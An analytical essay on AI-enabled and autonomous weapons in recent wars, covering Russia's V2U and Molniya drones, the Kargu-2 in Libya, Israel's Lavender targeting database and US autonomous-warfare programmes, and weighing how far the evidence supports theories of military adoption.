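The V2U is a Russian loitering munition that can search for and select targets with AI, according to Ukrainian military intelligence findings reported in Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). Russia has reportedly flown it in groups of two to about six. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* reports that Beskrestnov counted 30 to 50 flights a day in three parts of the front in May 2025. That is 900 to 1,500 a month, a serious deployment but a tiny one in a war where Ukraine alone uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month.

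It is unclear whether an operator can control Russia's V2U strike drone. CSIS analyst Kateryna Bondar's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026) concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system. Ukrainian technicians found no equipment for an operator's link in the V2Us they examined, and the drones appear to coordinate by recognising markings painted on one another, which would be unnecessary if they could communicate by radio. But UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals specifications of Russia’s AI-powered V2U strike drone* describes a manual mode that works through a Ukrainian mobile-phone SIM card.

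Both descriptions could be correct if Russia has built more than one version. Operators might be able to supervise a V2U with a SIM card where there is a phone signal, but not elsewhere. Russia would then have accepted a weapon that its operators needed the enemy's phone network to control.

Other assessments seem to contradict Bondar's. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, published in June 2025 by ISW, an American institute that tracks the war, found that drones with machine learning still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying targets. CSIS, in an article that Bondar co-wrote, states that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", but later that Russia is fielding fully autonomous systems. These statements are compatible only if "end-to-end" means more than "fully autonomous", such as a drone that receives a goal and plans its own route and attack. A weapon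 can select and engage a target without being able to plan in this way.

Most of the evidence comes from wreckage that Ukraine has examined, and Ukraine has an interest in presenting Russia as reckless. A V2U that works as intended destroys its own computer, so investigators mainly see those that failed. They can establish what the software could do, but usually not whether it chose the target in a particular attack. Russia's deputy defence minister, Yunus-bek Yevkurov, confirmed in August 2026 that the army was making more use of FPV drones that find and strike targets themselves, according to *俄军加大使用自行打击目标的带有人工智能无人机* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency 俄罗斯卫星通讯社. Yevkurov was also discussing interceptors, so some of these drones may attack only other aircraft.

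### Three deaths at a petrol station

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded beside a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a student and two men. It was flying in a group of about six drones, and none was transmitting radio signals. Ukrainian investigators found that the Molniyas used against the city had cameras but no antennas to link them to an operator, and that one contained terrain images and code for recognising types of target. Bondar called the strike the first documented case in which a Russian drone with an autonomous system killed civilians, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

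News reports described the drone as fully autonomous, but that is debatable under the American definition. Investigators believe that an operator sent it to that petrol station and that its software was meant to pick out the propane tanks there. If so, a person selected the target and the drone selected where to hit it. It would have been more autonomous if it could have attacked similar tanks elsewhere after drifting off course.

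The drone failed to get around a building near the station and exploded there. Its AI does not seem to have mistaken one object for another. A person had already chosen to attack a place where civilians buy fuel, so a drone with perfect software might have killed even more of them. The strike therefore tells us little about how well machines distinguish targets, but it is good evidence that Russia will attack the middle of a city with a weapon it cannot call back.

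Ukraine says Russia began testing jet-powered drones against Zaporizhzhia in May. Dozens have since attacked Ukraine by day. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, cites an analyst who thinks Russia is using the attacks on Kyiv, which involved 60 to 65 drones in 48 hours, to calibrate AI guidance. The analyst infers this from the timing, since drones are more effective at night but cameras work better in daylight. If the analyst is right, Russia is learning how its weapons behave by using them on a populated city, whereas a military that insisted on predictability would learn this before using them.

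AIN argues that cheap weapons make such caution unnecessary, because launching them in large numbers would make up for even a 25 per cent error rate. Launching more drones makes up for misses, but it also means more hits on the wrong buildings. Russia can treat both misses and mistaken hits as waste only because the buildings hit by mistake are in Ukraine.

### Drones that units stopped using

Some Ukrainian units have rejected Western drones after trying them in combat. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that soldiers of Ukraine's security service, the SBU, stopped using Anduril's Altius drones in 2024 after finding that they crashed and missed their targets, and had not used them since. In response to the report, which covered several of its products, Anduril said that such failures were a normal part of developing weapons and did not point to a fundamental flaw.

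The German company Helsing had similar trouble with the HX-2, an attack drone it advertises as resistant to jamming because of its onboard AI. Bloomberg reported in early 2026 that only about a quarter of the drones had launched successfully in a Ukrainian unit's front-line trials, that some of the promised AI functions were missing, and that Ukraine was holding off on further orders. Helsing disputed the account and defended the drone's performance.

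These reports mostly concern reliability. Soldiers did not complain that the Altius chose the wrong targets or ignored an order to stop. Militaries would presumably have responded the same way to a crude remotely piloted drone that crashed as often. If the report about missing AI functions is correct, the HX-2's problem was partly too little autonomy.

Governments can still acquire drones that a front-line unit has rejected. Taiwan received its first Altius drones in August 2025, after the SBU had stopped using them, and in February 2026 a German parliamentary committee approved an initial order of HX-2s worth about €270 million. Both makers may have fixed the faults by then. Peacetime buyers also cannot test the drones in combat as Ukrainian soldiers did, and the public has to choose between anonymous accounts from users and denials from companies with large contracts at stake.

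### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge. In 2021 many news outlets reported that one had hunted down people in Libya without human orders. If true, this would be the clearest early counterexample to the claim. Their source was a report to the UN Security Council by a panel of experts monitoring the arms embargo on Libya.

The panel reported that in 2020, forces allied with the government in Tripoli pursued the retreating troops and supply convoys of the commander Khalifa Haftar. It listed the Kargu-2 among the weapons used and called it a lethal autonomous weapon, programmed to attack without a data connection to its operator. The panel called this "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

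The panel described what the Kargu-2 could do, but did not identify any strike in which the drone selected its own target, or anyone killed in such a strike. It also did not explain how it knew which mode the operators had used. A pilot can control the drone too, and wreckage from a piloted attack might look the same as wreckage from an autonomous one. The drone's maker, STM, had advertised machine learning and autonomous functions, but after the reports STM's chief executive told Nikkei that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button.

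The Libyan case therefore neither refutes nor supports the claim. The panel was investigating which countries had broken the embargo, so it only had to show that the drone was in Libya.

### Lavender and software that recommends targets

Israel's Lavender is a database, not a weapon, but reports about it are relevant to how much error a military will accept when choosing whom to attack. *+972 Magazine* and the Hebrew site *Local Call* described it in April 2024, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. According to the officers, Lavender scored people in Gaza on how closely their data resembled those of known militants, and at one point it marked as many as 37,000 as suspects. The army checked several hundred of Lavender's results by hand, found that about 90 per cent were right, and approved its widespread use.

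If that sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 had little or no connection to a militant group. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. At that rate, one person could approve the whole list in about 206 hours. This check would catch a woman the software had listed by mistake, but not a male police officer or a man who shared a militant's name.

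The Israeli military denied this account. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. Both sides say that people approved the strikes, but they disagree about how much checking that approval involved. The officers' account is detailed and several of them support its main points, but they were anonymous and nobody outside the military has been able to check the sample.

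If the officers are right, the Israeli army could roughly predict how many people it would wrongly target, but did not know which ones. It accepted this under the pressure of war, when it wanted more targets than analysts could find by hand. This counts against the idea that militaries always insist on knowing whom they will hit. But the bombs went where crews sent them, so the case does not show that Israel would accept a weapon that chose its own targets with the same error rate.

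The United States also used targeting software in its 2026 war with Iran. Palantir's Maven system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to "How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI" (Newsweek, November 2026). Maven helps people find and choose targets, whereas an autonomous weapon selects and attacks them itself once activated. This distinction matters less if approval becomes automatic, a risk that witnesses raised at a congressional hearing described in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

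### What the United States is buying

The Pentagon set up the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in late 2025 to replace Replicator, an earlier programme for fielding large numbers of drones quickly. Its initial budget was $225 million, and the request for fiscal year 2027 was roughly $54 billion, about 240 times as much, according to CSIS.

In September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of drones and robots across the armed forces. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command would have a four-star commander and some of the powers of a separate service, but the department needs legislation to establish it in full. Each service will set up its own component, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026). An internal memo of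 30 November calls for a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027. According to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate existing powers to the command if Congress does not act.

Despite the name, little in these plans requires weapons that choose their own targets. Vincent reports that the memo gives the command's mission as building "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and "winning the cost exchange". Remotely piloted drones can serve both aims. One of the first weapons the Pentagon chose for Replicator was the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition whose operator selects the target on a screen. The Pentagon's later Drone Dominance programme set out to buy hundreds of thousands of cheap attack drones, and military pilots flew the drones in its first competition.

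Ukraine and Russia both bought remotely operated drones in huge numbers first and added software to them later. Mass purchases of drones are therefore poor evidence that a military has accepted autonomous target selection. They may still lead to it, because an army with a million drones and a few thousand pilots has a strong incentive to let each pilot supervise many drones, and then to let the drones act without waiting for the pilot's decision. CSIS urges the United States to begin experimenting with autonomy in exercises now, which suggests that it thinks the country has done too little of this so far.

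The size of the budget request and Hegseth's instruction to put speed ahead of perfect alignment also fit the argument that competition drives adoption. But American forces have not publicly fielded an equivalent of the V2U, and the money could just as easily pay for more operator consoles as for systems that need fewer operators.

### How the theories fare in war

When the datalink fails, Ukrainian units have mostly found ways to carry on with a target that a person chose, by locking on early or by using a cable. They may also have let drones choose targets near Bakhmut, where they expected to find only enemy forces. If operator control were strictly necessary, commanders would ground their drones or let them abort instead. This suggests that losing control is a serious drawback, but one that commanders will accept if they can limit the consequences in other ways, as navies did with homing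 torpedoes.

Russia fits the theory's prediction about militaries that care little about whom they hit. It has flown drones without operators into a city, and according to Bondar it continues to develop the V2U despite civilian casualties. A military that required predictability for its own sake would have restricted the weapon to the front.

The prediction that desperate states will accept unpredictable weapons sooner fits the evidence less well. Ukraine is fighting for its survival and Russia is not, yet Beskrestnov, according to Скубей, concedes that Russia has overtaken Ukraine in using AI on drones and that Ukraine does not yet use it on a large scale. Lack of access to the technology is an unlikely explanation, because the computers are commercial products that cost a few hundred dollars.

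A better explanation is that the same mistake harms Ukraine more than Russia. Ukraine fights mostly on its own territory, so a drone that picks the wrong target is likely to hit Ukrainian soldiers or civilians. Ukraine also depends on weapons and money from governments whose voters might object. When a Russian V2U goes wrong beyond the front line, it also kills Ukrainians, which does Russia little harm. In the terms of the shipping example, c is higher for Ukraine than for Russia, and this difference seems to have outweighed Ukraine's greater need.

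Competition may be narrowing the gap. Ukraine says Russia began testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia about two months before Ukraine's own tests in Crimea became public. The timing suggests competition, but Ukrainian engineers were working on autonomous attacks well before then, and jamming gave them a reason to do so whether or not Russia was testing autonomous drones.

It is unknown whether Russia would restrict the V2U to protect its own soldiers. There appear to be no public reports of a V2U attacking Russian troops, but the Russian army would have good reason to keep such an attack secret.
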